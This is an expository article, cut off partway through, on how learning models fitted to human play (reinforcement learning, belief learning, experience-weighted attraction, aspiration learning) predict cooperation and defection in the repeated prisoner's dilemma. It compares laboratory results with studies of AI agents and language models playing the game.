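# What models of human learning in games predict about AI agents drifting toward defection

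## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what counts as drift

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same two players play repeatedly, each can respond to a defection by defecting in the next round, and that threat can make it worthwhile to keep cooperating. Economists have run experiments with people playing the repeated game since the 1970s and have fitted models of learning to the players' choices. Computer scientists now have learning programs play it, from simple algorithms that store a small table of values to neural networks and language models.

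Some AI agents end up defecting almost all the time in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. People sometimes do too, and models of human learning predict fairly well when they will. It is less clear whether the same models predict what AI agents do, partly because several quite different things look like drift toward defection on a chart of cooperation rates.

### The game and its notation

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University undergraduates play a laboratory version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned 50 points and the cooperator earned 12. Two defectors earned 25 each, and two cooperators earned R each, where R was 32, 40 or 48. This version is a convenient worked example because other researchers have since run learning algorithms on the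 same payoffs.

To compare experiments, economists put the payoffs on a common scale. They subtract the payoff for mutual defection from every payoff, then divide by how much more mutual cooperation pays than mutual defection (here R − 25). This leaves two numbers, g and l.

| Own move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −l |
| Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

In rescaled payoffs, the gain from defecting on a cooperator is g, and the loss from cooperating with a defector is l. With R = 40, g is 10/15, or 0.67, and l is 13/15, or 0.87. Researchers usually also require g to be smaller than 1 + l, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. The rescaling looks harmless for people, since Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers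 and found that it had no significant effect on cooperation.

After each round, the computer continues the game with probability δ, the discount factor. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, because the players reach that round only with probability δ. A supergame is the full sequence of rounds with one partner. It lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds at δ = 1/2 and four at δ = 3/4, the two values in the 2011 experiment. When a supergame ended, the computer re-paired the subjects, and each subject played between 23 and 77 supergames in a session.

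A strategy is a complete rule for playing a supergame. Four of them matter for both people and machines:

- **Always defect (AllD)**: defect in every round.
- **Tit-for-tat**: cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move.
- **Grim trigger**: cooperate until either player defects, then defect for good.
- **Win-stay-lose-shift**: cooperate first, then cooperate only if both players made the same move in the last round. In effect the player repeats a move that earned 1 or 1 + g and switches after earning 0 or −l.

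The last three look identical as long as nobody defects. After a single mistaken defection, two grim-trigger players never cooperate again, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and two win-stay-lose-shift players both defect once and then go back to cooperating.

### Two thresholds for cooperation

Suppose a player is certain that the partner uses grim trigger. Cooperating throughout earns 1 in every round, for an expected total of 1 + δ + δ² + …, which is 1/(1−δ). Defecting earns 1 + g at once and nothing afterwards, since the partner now defects for good and the best reply to that is to defect as well. Cooperating is at least as good when

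1/(1−δ) ≥ 1 + g, that is, when δ ≥ g/(1+g).

Above this threshold, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium, meaning neither gains by changing strategy alone. Below it, no other strategy can sustain mutual cooperation either, because grim trigger already imposes the harshest punishment the game allows.

Under the laboratory payoffs with R = 32, defecting on a cooperator gains 18 points once (50 instead of 32) and loses 7 points in every later round (25 instead of 32). The threshold is therefore 18/(18+7), or 0.72. With R = 40, it is 10/25, or 0.40. With R = 48, defecting gains only 2 points once and loses 23 in every later round, so the threshold falls to 0.08.

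Meeting this threshold makes cooperation possible, but not necessarily likely. It is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect, whatever δ is. The calculation omits l because a player who is certain of a cooperative partner has no reason to worry about cooperating alone. Real players do worry about it, and in the pooled human data cooperation falls as l rises.

A second threshold brings that worry in. Let the partner be equally likely to use grim trigger or AllD. Against a grim-trigger partner, grim trigger earns 1/(1−δ) and AllD earns 1 + g. Against an AllD partner, grim trigger loses l in the first round and earns nothing after that, while AllD earns 0 throughout. Grim trigger does at least as well on average when

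½ · 1/(1−δ) − ½ · l ≥ ½ · (1 + g).

Doubling both sides and moving l across gives 1/(1−δ) ≥ 1 + g + l, or

δ ≥ (g+l)/(1+g+l).

Game theorists then call grim trigger risk-dominant over AllD. The threshold now depends on the 13 points a lone cooperator loses by earning 12 instead of 25, as well as on the temptation. With R = 32, the threshold is (18+13)/(18+13+7) = 31/38, or about 0.82. It falls to 23/38 (about 0.61) with R = 40 and 15/38 (about 0.39) with R = 48.

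Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached a critical discount factor stricter than the equilibrium one from a set of axioms, and tested it in the laboratory. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, turn it into a single number, the risk-dominance margin:

ΔRD = δ − (g+l)/(1+g+l).

A positive margin means that conditional cooperation beats constant defection when the partner is equally likely to play either strategy. These even odds are a fixed reference point, not an estimate of what players believe. The margin is the same for tit-for-tat as for grim trigger, because both stop cooperating with an AllD partner after one round. But a player using win-stay-lose-shift against AllD returns to cooperating every second round and loses l each time, so ΔRD understates how risky that strategy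 is.

### The basin of attraction of always-defect

Instead of fixing the odds at one half, one can solve for the odds at which a player is indifferent. If the partner uses grim trigger with probability p and AllD otherwise, the two strategies earn the same at

p* = (1−δ)l / (1 − (1−δ)(1+g−l)).

AllD is the better choice for any belief between 0 and p*. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) defines this interval as the basin of attraction of AllD, with p* as its size. If the size is 0.8, cooperating makes sense only for a player who thinks the partner is at least 80% likely to cooperate. When δ is below the equilibrium threshold, no belief justifies cooperation, and economists set the size to 1.

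| R | g | l | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | ΔRD at δ = 1/2 | ΔRD at δ = 3/4 | Basin at δ = 1/2 | Basin at δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.72 | 0.82 | −0.32 | −0.07 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 48 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The two measures always put a game on the same side of the line, since ΔRD is zero exactly when the basin is one half, but they can rank games differently by distance from it. For example, by ΔRD, the game with R = 32 and δ = 3/4 is more favorable to cooperation than the game with R = 40 and δ = 1/2 (−0.07 against −0.11), but by the basin it is less favorable (0.81 against 0.72). Subjects in the 2011 experiment cooperated somewhat more in the game with δ = 3/4, in 26% of first rounds against 19%. One pair of treatments is weak evidence,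 but Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also got slightly worse predictions when they used the basin instead of ΔRD.

### What counts as drift

Drift toward defection means a fall in the probability of cooperating as a learner gains experience. The clearest human case is R = 32 with δ = 1/2, where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that 29% of subjects opened with cooperation in supergames that began within the first ten rounds of a session, compared with 5.5% in supergames that began after 110 rounds. Experimenters tend to track the opening move because supergames differ in length and every later move depends on what the partner has already done.

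A low starting rate is different from drift, and a group that starts with more cooperation can still drift toward defection. At R = 40, 54% of subjects cooperated in the first round of their first supergame when δ was 1/2, and only 37% when δ was 3/4. From that round alone, one would conclude that a longer future discourages cooperation. But across all supergames, first-round cooperation averaged 19% when δ was 1/2 and 61% when δ was 3/4, because cooperation fell in the first group and rose in the second.

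In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models play ten-round games. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, including the first, so whatever caused its defection happened before the game began. Affonso also reports that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models dropped from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. He calls such shifts generational drift, but they are differences between separately trained models, not changes in a single model as it played.

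Defection near a known last round also needs to be separated from drift. If both players know that round ten is the last, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so a self-interested player defects there. Since both players will defect in round ten anyway, a defection in round nine can't be punished either, and the same reasoning runs back to round one. This is called backward induction, and language models vary widely in whether they act on even its first step. In Affonso's data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters kept up its usual contribution at all but one of the sampling temperatures tried, even when the prompt made the final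 round explicit.

People learn how to play near a known ending, which makes drift harder to identify. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one. Their subjects came to cooperate conditionally up to some round and defect from then on, and with experience that round moved earlier. In the earlier experiments with games of eight or ten rounds, cooperation in round one also rose with experience. An average over all rounds therefore combines rising cooperation at the start of the game with falling cooperation near the end. Comparing the same round across supergames separates these trends, and random termination removes the known ending.

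What counts as drift also depends on whether the players know when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports models that cooperated at rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through all 15 rounds of a game. The first version counted this as a departure from backward induction. But the models had not been told when the game would end, and the second version withdraws the comparison.

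### Where an AI agent's learning happens

A person in the laboratory uses the same memory to react to the current partner and to carry lessons to the next. An AI agent may do these two things separately. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes how experience can change a language model agent through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or through its context, the text it reads before acting. Changing the context needs no training and takes effect on the next task, but space is limited. Weight changes last, but they require training, and an update that helps on one task can hurt on another.

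Context alone can improve a model's performance substantially. On coding and other tool-using tasks, Mirtaheri and colleagues raised a model's mean success rate from 28.8% to 49.4% by letting it reread its earlier attempts, and adding weight updates raised it to 51.6%. Those tasks are not games, so we can't infer from them whether cooperation would rise or fall.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) study both kinds of learning in the prisoner's dilemma itself. Their neural-network agents play episodes of 100 rounds. Within an episode, the weights stay fixed and the agent adapts by reading the history of play. Across episodes, training changes the weights. Agents that trained only against another learning agent ended in mutual defection. This is drift in the weights, which one can see only by comparing early episodes with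 late ones.

Q-learning, an older and simpler method, stores an estimated long-run payoff for each action in each situation, rather than weights of this kind, and revises one entry after every round of training. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) freeze the stored values once training ends and then record 1,000 further rounds. The algorithm plays a fixed strategy during those rounds, so any drift has already ended.

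If each supergame opens a new conversation and nobody updates the weights, a language model starts every supergame in the same state, so it cannot drift from one to the next as the New York students did. It can still adapt in context, within a game or across several games in one long conversation. Even then, a falling cooperation rate is weak evidence of learning, because a tit-for-tat player facing a defector switches from cooperation to defection after one round without learning anything. A changed response to the same recent moves would be better evidence, for instance if a model forgave a defection in round three but punished the same defection in round thirty.

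### Three grades of prediction

A model of human learning can be right about an AI agent to different degrees. The easiest thing to predict is whether cooperation rises or falls with experience. It is harder to predict the values of g, l and δ at which a fall turns into a rise, and hardest to predict the level at which cooperation settles. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model predicts all three for people, and ΔRD marks roughly where the reversal comes.

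Predicting the direction of change is a weak test by itself, since a model that always forecasts decline will look good on any collection of defecting agents. Predicting the reversal from falling to rising cooperation is a better test because the model has to be right on both sides of it. In the 2011 experiment, 15 sessions had a δ above the equilibrium threshold. Cooperation ended higher than it began in seven of them and lower in eight, so that threshold predicted a rise no better than a coin toss. Of the nine sessions with a positive ΔRD, six rose and three fell. Risk dominance therefore does better, but on only nine sessions, and a positive ΔRD doesn't determine how much players cooperate. With R = 48, where ΔRD is positive at both values of δ, first-round cooperation averaged 39% at δ = 1/2 and 85% at δ = 3/4.

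The model's predicted levels of cooperation are also the predictions least likely to apply to machines, because its parameters were fitted to people. They describe how fast a student changes behavior over a few dozen supergames. Kasberger and colleagues trained their algorithms until neither had changed its policy for 100 million rounds, or until the total reached a billion rounds. A human learning rate has no obvious meaning on that scale, but the sign of ΔRD depends only on the game, so it is the same for people and algorithms.

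## How models of human learning update, and when each predicts defection

The risk-dominance margin describes a game, while a learning model describes how a player responds to payoffs. Economists have fitted three main kinds of learning model to human play. In reinforcement learning, a player repeats actions that have earned high payoffs. In belief learning, a player estimates how often the partner cooperates and chooses an action based on that estimate. Experience-weighted attraction (EWA) combines the two. All three keep a running score for each action, called its attraction, and make actions with higher scores more likely, but they differ in which payoffs enter the score.

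Economists first wrote these models for single actions. In each round, the player chooses between cooperating (C) and defecting (D), and C has the same score whether the partner has just cooperated or just defected, so the player cannot represent tit-for-tat. The examples below use a dilemma that pays 5 to a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 to a lone cooperator, so g is 1 and l is 0.5.

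### Reinforcement learning

Psychologists have known since the 1890s that people and animals tend to repeat choices that turned out well. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, turned this into a rule with almost no parts. If a player chooses action k in round t and earns x, then

q_k(t+1) = q_k(t) + x,

and the scores of all other actions stay the same. The probability of choosing k is its share of the total score, q_k divided by the sum of all the q's. Only the player's own payoff goes in. The player needs no information about the partner's payoffs and makes no guess about what the other action would have earned.

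Suppose C and D start with 5 points each, for the total of 10 that Roth and Erev used in their simulations. After one round of mutual cooperation, C has 8 of 13 points, and the probability of cooperating rises from 50% to 62%. It falls instead to 33% after defecting against a cooperator and to 45% after mutual defection. Cooperating alone earns nothing and leaves it at 50%. If the partner cooperates half the time, these four outcomes are equally likely and the average probability is 47.6%, slightly below the starting 50%.

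The step is downward from any starting point. Write p for the probability of cooperating and S for the total score. When the partner cooperates, the expected change in p is

p(1−p) · [3/(S+3) − 5/(S+5)],

which is negative for every positive S. When the partner defects, it is −p(1−p)/(S+1). So this rule predicts drift toward defection whatever the partner does, and a lucky run of mutual cooperation only delays it.

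The drift also slows, because a payoff of 5 shifts the choice probabilities less when the total is 500 than when it is 10. Once both players are defecting, each round adds 1 point to D and nothing to C, but C keeps the points it already has. A player with 5 points on each action would need about 490 such rounds to bring cooperation down to 1%. Theorists have proved that the rule eliminates dominated actions in the limit when all players use it, and in a single round D dominates C. But experiments don't run to the limit, and Roth and Erev argued that a model's predictions for the period when learning starts to level off matter more than its long-run predictions. In their simulations of an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it, play stayed far from the perfect equilibrium for thousands of rounds.

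Small changes to the rule alter its long-run outcome. Roth and Erev tried a cutoff that permanently removes any action whose probability falls below 1%, and they noted that a dominated action could then survive by luck. In the example above, the two players could eliminate defection by both cooperating for 164 consecutive rounds, though the chance of this is about four in ten million if they start out equally likely to cooperate or defect. A more consequential change adds experimentation by crediting a small share ε of each payoff to the action the player did not take. With two actions and ε = 0.05, two such players would level off at about 6% cooperation instead of zero, so a low, steady rate of cooperation is not evidence that either player is trying to rebuild trust.

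The rule became known for predicting play in other games. Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, collected the experiments they could find with at least 100 rounds and a unique equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning that players must randomise. A reinforcement model with one parameter predicted play better than the equilibrium did. Such models do less well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, revisit a classic experiment by Rapoport and Chammah, in which fixed pairs played the same dilemma for 300 rounds without knowing how many there would be. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection −1, while a lone defector gained 10 and the lone cooperator lost 10. Cooperation rose from about 30% in the second block of 50 rounds to above 50% in the last, whereas simple learning models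 predict that it would fall.

A later replication separated the learning from the relationship. Danieli ran groups of four people, split into two fixed pairs, and cooperation reached 65% in the last 50 rounds. In a second condition, Danieli re-matched the four at random after every round, and cooperation in the last block was 15%. Each person still met the same partner in about a third of rounds, yet that was not enough to sustain cooperation. The simple models are therefore roughly right about changing partners and wrong about fixed ones. They omit what Erev and Roth call teaching and reciprocation: a player may cooperate now because doing so changes what the partner does next. (Extensions of EWA add players who do exactly this.)

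*The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games* gives more direct evidence that learning drives both the rise and the fall of cooperation. Bereby-Meyer and Roth added random noise to the payoffs, which psychologists know slows learning. Among people who met a new opponent each time, cooperation decayed more slowly. Among people playing the repeated game, cooperation was substantially lower, even though they could see their partner's past moves perfectly. These opposite effects are hard to explain if people arrive with a fixed taste for cooperating.

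### Belief learning

In fictitious play, the oldest model of belief learning, a player treats the partner as someone who cooperates with some fixed probability and estimates that probability from past play. Let b be the estimate. In the basic version, b is the share of past rounds in which the partner cooperated. A weighted version gives recent rounds more influence:

b(t+1) = (1−r)·b(t) + r·c(t),

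where c(t) is 1 if the partner has just cooperated and 0 otherwise, and r sets how fast old observations fade. The expected payoff is 3b from cooperating and 5b + (1−b), or 1 + 4b, from defecting.

A player who always took the better action would defect in every round, since 1 + 4b exceeds 3b for any belief. To match human play, modellers let the player make mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The usual choice rule is the logit:

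P(C) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ·(1 + b))),

where 1 + b is the expected advantage of defecting and λ measures sensitivity to payoffs. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, give such noise a different reading: each player's payoffs include small private disturbances, so that play looks random from outside even if every choice is a best reply.

Belief learning predicts defection, but not necessarily a drift toward it. With sensitivity λ = 1, a player who expects the partner to cooperate half the time cooperates 18% of the time. A player who comes to expect only defection cooperates 27% of the time, because in this game defecting gains less against a defector than against a cooperator. Two such players would start at 18% and settle near 23%. Cooperation falls with pessimism only when l, the gain from defecting against a defector, is larger than g, the gain from defecting against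 a cooperator. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's game with R = 32, g is larger, so the model predicts that cooperation rises slowly as players become more pessimistic, but their subjects' opening cooperation fell steeply at δ = 1/2. To reproduce that fall, a modeller has to add an initial leaning toward cooperation that wears off, or let λ grow with experience.

Erev and Roth describe the same learning without beliefs. They score every action, taken or not, by what it earned or would have earned, using score ← (1−r)·score + r·payoff. Because expected payoffs are linear in b, these scores rank the actions the same way as tracking the partner does. Erev and Roth also divide λ by a running measure of regret, so choices become less sensitive to the scores when the player has recently missed out on a lot. With r = 0.45 and λ = 2.7, both estimated in a separate study of individual decisions, the model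 predicted play in ten randomly selected constant-sum games about as accurately as the average of 17 observed pairs would have. Equilibrium predicted play about as accurately as one pair would have. At r = 0.45, an observation loses almost half its weight every round, so the model's memory is very short compared with basic fictitious play, which averages over all past rounds.

A learner that knows what both actions would have earned may not always defect, because the result also depends on its choice rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information* gives conditions under which such a learner ends up choosing each action in proportion to its expected payoff. Adding 1 to every payoff in the running example makes them all positive, and choosing in proportion would then mean 38% cooperation. Adding 10 instead would mean 47%. In both versions, defecting still pays more in every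 case, by the same amounts.

### Experience-weighted attraction

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, put reinforcement and belief learning in one formula. The player receives a payoff from the action taken and also considers what each other action would have earned against the partner's actual move. The action taken is credited with its full payoff, and every other action with a fraction w of its hypothetical one. If A_j is the attraction of action j and π_j(t) is what j earned or would have earned in round t, then

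N(t) = ρ·N(t−1) + 1

A_j(t) = [φ·N(t−1)·A_j(t−1) + m_j·π_j(t)] / N(t),

where m_j is 1 for the action taken and w for the others. N counts past experience, with older rounds discounted by ρ, and φ discounts old attractions. A logit rule then turns attractions into probabilities: P(C) = 1/(1 + exp(λ·(A_D − A_C))).

Setting w = 0 and ρ = 0 gives reinforcement learning in which payoffs accumulate. Setting w = 1 and ρ = φ gives weighted fictitious play, because scoring every action by what it would have earned is equivalent to responding to the partner's past behaviour. Standard Q-learning is also at the w = 0 end, because it updates only the action taken.

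Camerer and Ho fitted the parameters to part of their human data and predicted the rest. The estimates of w were generally around 0.50, with φ between about 0.8 and 1 and ρ anywhere from 0 to φ. People seem to give the payoffs they would have earned from other choices about half the weight of the payoffs they received, but the pattern varied by game. Camerer and Ho generally rejected both special cases, although belief models did better in some constant-sum games. *Functional EWA*, a later paper by Camerer, Ho and Chong, replaced most of the free parameters with functions of the player's experience and compared models over ten games. Some version of EWA generally predicted new data best, while one kind of reinforcement learning did well in games with mixed-strategy equilibria. A w of 0.50 is therefore a reasonable starting guess for a new game, but the best value may differ.

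This example of how w works in the dilemma keeps N at 1, so the model adds up payoffs without averaging them, and ignores forgetting for now. After mutual cooperation, C gains the 3 points the player earned. D would have earned 5, so it gains 5w. C therefore gains more than D only if w is below 0.6. The same calculation applies to the other outcomes.

| Own move, partner's move | C gains | D gains | Net push toward C at w = 0 | At w = 0.5 | At w = 1 |
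|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3 | 5w | 3 | 0.5 | −2 |
| C, D | 0 | w | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D, C | 3w | 5 | −5 | −3.5 | −2 |
| D, D | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that can push a player toward cooperating, and at w = 0.5 the push is weak. One successful defection cancels seven rounds of it. So a w below 0.6 permits cooperation to sustain itself without making it likely. If both players cooperate with probability p, the average push at w = 0.5 is

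3.5p² − 2p − 1,

which is positive only when p exceeds 0.89. At w = 0 the corresponding figure is 0.65. Two learners who start near even odds will usually drift to defection in either case, while two who already cooperate nearly all the time may lock in. Above w = 0.6 there is no such region.

Roth and Erev's rule also ignores unchosen actions, but it predicts a fall in cooperation from any starting point because it turns scores into choices differently. Under the logit rule, only the gap between scores matters, and a player who cooperates 90% of the time keeps that gap in C's favor by regularly adding 3s to C and rarely adding a 5 to D. Under Roth and Erev's proportional rule, the rare 5 raises D's small share by enough to outweigh all the 3s. Two models that use the same information can therefore give different predictions about whether established cooperation lasts, depending on the rule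 for turning scores into choices, which economists often choose for convenience.

The EWA update also omits the discount factor δ, and this gap matters more for comparisons with laboratory results. When learners choose a single action each round, δ affects the model only through how long the same two learners stay together. Yet at R = 40, Dal Bó and Fréchette's subjects learned to defect when δ was 1/2 and to cooperate when it was 3/4.

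### Adding a constant to every payoff

The cut-off of 0.6 is the ratio 3/5, and that ratio is not a property of the dilemma. If the experimenter adds c to every payoff, the cut-off becomes

(3 + c)/(5 + c).

Adding 5 to every payoff raises the threshold on w to 0.8, and adding 100 raises it to 0.98. Subtracting 1 lowers it to 0.5, and once the added constant c reaches −3, mutual cooperation no longer favours C at any w. The constant doesn't change what a player gains by defecting, so g, l and ΔRD stay the same. EWA is unaffected only at w = 1, because the constant then enters both scores equally and cancels.

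The choice of constant can change the prediction. With Dal Bó and Fréchette's payoffs in raw points, the cut-off is R/50, or 0.64, 0.80 and 0.96 for R = 32, 40 and 48, so a player with w = 0.5 would find mutual cooperation self-reinforcing in all three games. With the rescaled payoffs, which subtract the 25 points for mutual defection, the cut-off is 1/(1+g), or 0.28, 0.60 and 0.92, and the same player drifts away from mutual cooperation at R = 32. Anyone who reports that EWA predicts defection in a game therefore has to state which zero point was used. The same problem affects artificial learners that update only the action taken, since programmers also choose the zero point of a reward, often without much thought.

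Adding a constant to all payoffs does affect how people learn, but not in the way the formula suggests. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, start from an experiment in which people guessed 500 times which of two events would occur, where one had a 70% chance. Some people earned 4 points for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. For others, both payoffs were 2 or 4 points lower. People learned to pick the likelier event more slowly when they could not lose points. In a new experiment, 56 students played a two-player game and showed a similar but smaller effect. They chose the action with the better record 67.9% of the time when they could lose half a point, and 63.2% of the time when the payoffs were 0 and 1.

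However, adding a larger constant, which moved the payoffs from −6 and −2 to 2 and 6, made no significant difference. Erev and colleagues conclude that even a small constant can matter a great deal when all the payoffs are near zero, but that enlarging it adds little as the payoffs move away from zero. Most learning models of the time missed the original effect, and the one that captured it wrongly predicted a large effect for the bigger shift. The result for the bigger shift fits the finding from the pooled repeated-game data that rescaling payoffs does little to human cooperation. A model in which adding 100 points greatly changes the prospects for cooperation is probably wrong about people, even if it is right about some algorithms.

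### Learning against an aspiration level

In aspiration learning, the constant is the player's aspiration level A, the payoff that counts as good enough. The player in effect subtracts A from each payoff x, and becomes more likely to repeat the action if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. A payoff of 1 therefore makes an action less likely when A is greater than 1.

The psychologists Bush and Mosteller supplied the basic mechanism in the 1950s, by updating probabilities directly instead of keeping scores. In the version that the sociologists Macy and Flache applied to social dilemmas in 2002, the player first computes a satisfaction s = (x − A)/M, where M is the largest possible distance between a payoff and A. If p_k is the probability of the action just taken, then

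p_k ← p_k + β·s·(1 − p_k) if s is positive, and
p_k ← p_k + β·s·p_k if s is negative,

with β a step size between 0 and 1. As Roth and Erev point out, the size of a change here depends only on current probabilities and not on how much experience the player has, so learning need not slow down with time.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and A = 2, mutual cooperation satisfies both players and makes them more likely to cooperate. Mutual defection disappoints both, which also makes them more likely to cooperate. When one defects and the other cooperates, the defector is satisfied and the cooperator is disappointed, so both become more likely to defect. This rule is a gradual, noisy version of win-stay-lose-shift. Unlike the action-level models above, it tends to move players out of mutual defection.

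That force alone doesn't produce much cooperation. If both players cooperate with probability p, the expected change in p is

(β/3)·(1 − p)·[(1 − p)² − 4p²],

which is zero at p = 1/3. Above one third exploitation pushes the rate down, and below it disappointment with mutual defection pushes it up. But p = 1 is also a resting point, and chance can carry the pair there. With β = 1/2, each round of mutual cooperation removes a sixth of the remaining probability of defecting, so 24 such rounds in a row take both players from one third to 99%. After that, the pair may never defect again. Macy and Flache named this route stochastic collusion. It requires an aspiration between 1 and 3. A player who aspires to less than 1 is content with mutual defection, and one who aspires to more than 3 is content only when exploiting somebody.

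Aspirations can also depend on experience. Karandikar, Mookherjee, Ray and Vega-Redondo proved in 1998 that if aspirations slowly track a player's average payoff and occasionally receive small random shocks, the players can end up cooperating most of the time. Mutual defection satisfies players whose aspirations have sunk to 1, but a small upward shock makes them dissatisfied again, so they try other actions. The speed of adjustment matters, however. In the Bush–Mosteller rule, once aspirations climb to 3, mutual cooperation no longer reinforces cooperating, so it cannot rebuild the players' tendency to cooperate after a stray defection.

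Erev and colleagues tested a moving reference point against human data. In their model, the reference point moved 2% of the way toward a payoff below it and 1% of the way toward a payoff above it. This reproduced the slower learning of people who could only win, but it failed when larger constants were added to the payoffs. If each guess earned 100 or 104 points, the simulated player would treat every payoff as a gain for more than a hundred rounds and would still be choosing almost at random after 500.

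A model with a fixed aspiration, A, comes close to one of Danieli's results. If A is zero, so that gains please and losses disappoint, and the payoffs are 1, 10, −10 and −1, the expected change in the probability of cooperating, p, is zero at p = 1/(1 + √19), or 19%, whatever the step size. Danieli observed 15% cooperation among people who changed partners. The match is encouraging, but a single number and a convenient choice of A don't prove much. The same model does badly for fixed pairs. Mutual cooperation pays only 1 on a scale that runs to 10, so each such round removes at most a tenth of the remaining probability of defecting, and two players would almost never have enough of these rounds in a row within 300 rounds to settle into cooperation. Danieli's fixed pairs reached 65%, so something other than satisfaction was sustaining their cooperation.

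### Learning over whole strategies

The remaining possibility is that people learn about whole strategies, not about the individual actions C and D. A player might keep a score for tit-for-tat and a score for AllD, choose one of these strategies at the start of each supergame, and update the scores when it ends.

With δ = 3/4, the expected totals in the running example are as follows.

| Own strategy | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner plays AllD |
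|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 12 | 3 |
| AllD | 8 | 4 |

Defection no longer dominates. A belief learner now does better with tit-for-tat whenever it estimates the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat partner at above one fifth, the size of AllD's basin of attraction in this game. The prediction now also depends on the discount factor. At δ = 1/2, AllD and tit-for-tat each earn 6 against tit-for-tat, but AllD earns more against AllD, so even a slight doubt that the partner plays tit-for-tat moves the learner toward defection.

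The effect of w also changes. After two tit-for-tat players meet, tit-for-tat gains 12 and AllD gains 8w, so cooperation comes out ahead for every w up to 1. After an AllD player exploits a tit-for-tat partner, AllD gains 8 and tit-for-tat gains 12w, which is larger if w is above two thirds. A learner who pays close attention to foregone payoffs would therefore learn from a successful exploitation that cooperating would have earned more. In the action-by-action model, the same attention destroys cooperation. An estimate of w is little help in predicting whether a player will drift toward defection unless one also knows whether the player is choosing between actions or whole strategies.

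Learning about strategies is difficult because players see only moves. Someone who defects throughout against a partner who cooperated once and then defected cannot tell whether the partner was using tit-for-tat or grim trigger, or had changed their mind. What cooperating would have earned depends on which it was. For this reason, Roth and Erev had ruled out models that require players to observe strategies. Ioannou and Romero's *A Generalized Approach To Belief Learning In Repeated Games* instead maps each history of moves to beliefs about which strategies the partner might be using, and lets players update their strategies at different times rather than after every round. Ioannou and Romero added these features to three existing action-learning models and compared the results with human play in the prisoner's dilemma and other two-player games. The strategy versions fitted human play substantially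 better than the action versions.

Hanaki and colleagues used a simpler approach in 2005. Their simulated players chose among strategies that a machine with at most two internal states could carry out, including AllD, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift. The players learned by reinforcement, which does not require hypothetical payoffs but needs many supergames to try out even a short list of strategies. The players therefore went through a long period of learning before the simulated experiment began. This is a fair assumption for adults who arrive at a laboratory having dealt with other people all their lives, but it means that much of the cooperation comes from earlier learning that nobody observed.

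Studies that ask subjects about their beliefs support the idea that people think in strategies. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* asked players what they expected their partner to do in each round, then inferred which strategies they believed they were facing. These beliefs matched the main classes of strategy in use, and most people played strategies that made sense given their beliefs. People who played different strategies held different beliefs, and they tended to underestimate how many others were less cooperative than they were. In games with a known ending, that optimism helps explain why cooperation unravels slowly.

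Researchers have started to fit the same learning models to language models. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning and fictitious play as accounts of how language models play an inspection game, and included experience-weighted attraction (EWA) among the candidates for rock-paper-scissors. Before fitting such a model to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, researchers must choose what the learner scores, which need not be all actions or all strategies. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model, for example, experience changes only the first move of a supergame (one full run of the repeated game), and every later move depends on what happened in the round before.

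## A fitted model that predicts human cooperation rates

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder set out to predict how often people in a laboratory session would cooperate, using only the rules of the game and the number and length of the supergames. Their model, IRL-SG (initial-round learning with semi-grim strategies), applies reinforcement learning only to the first move. It assumes that players' later reactions to the previous round are the same in every game and at every stage of a session.

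### How the model works

The probability that a player cooperates in the first round of supergame s is

P(C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β·ΔRD + e(s)))).

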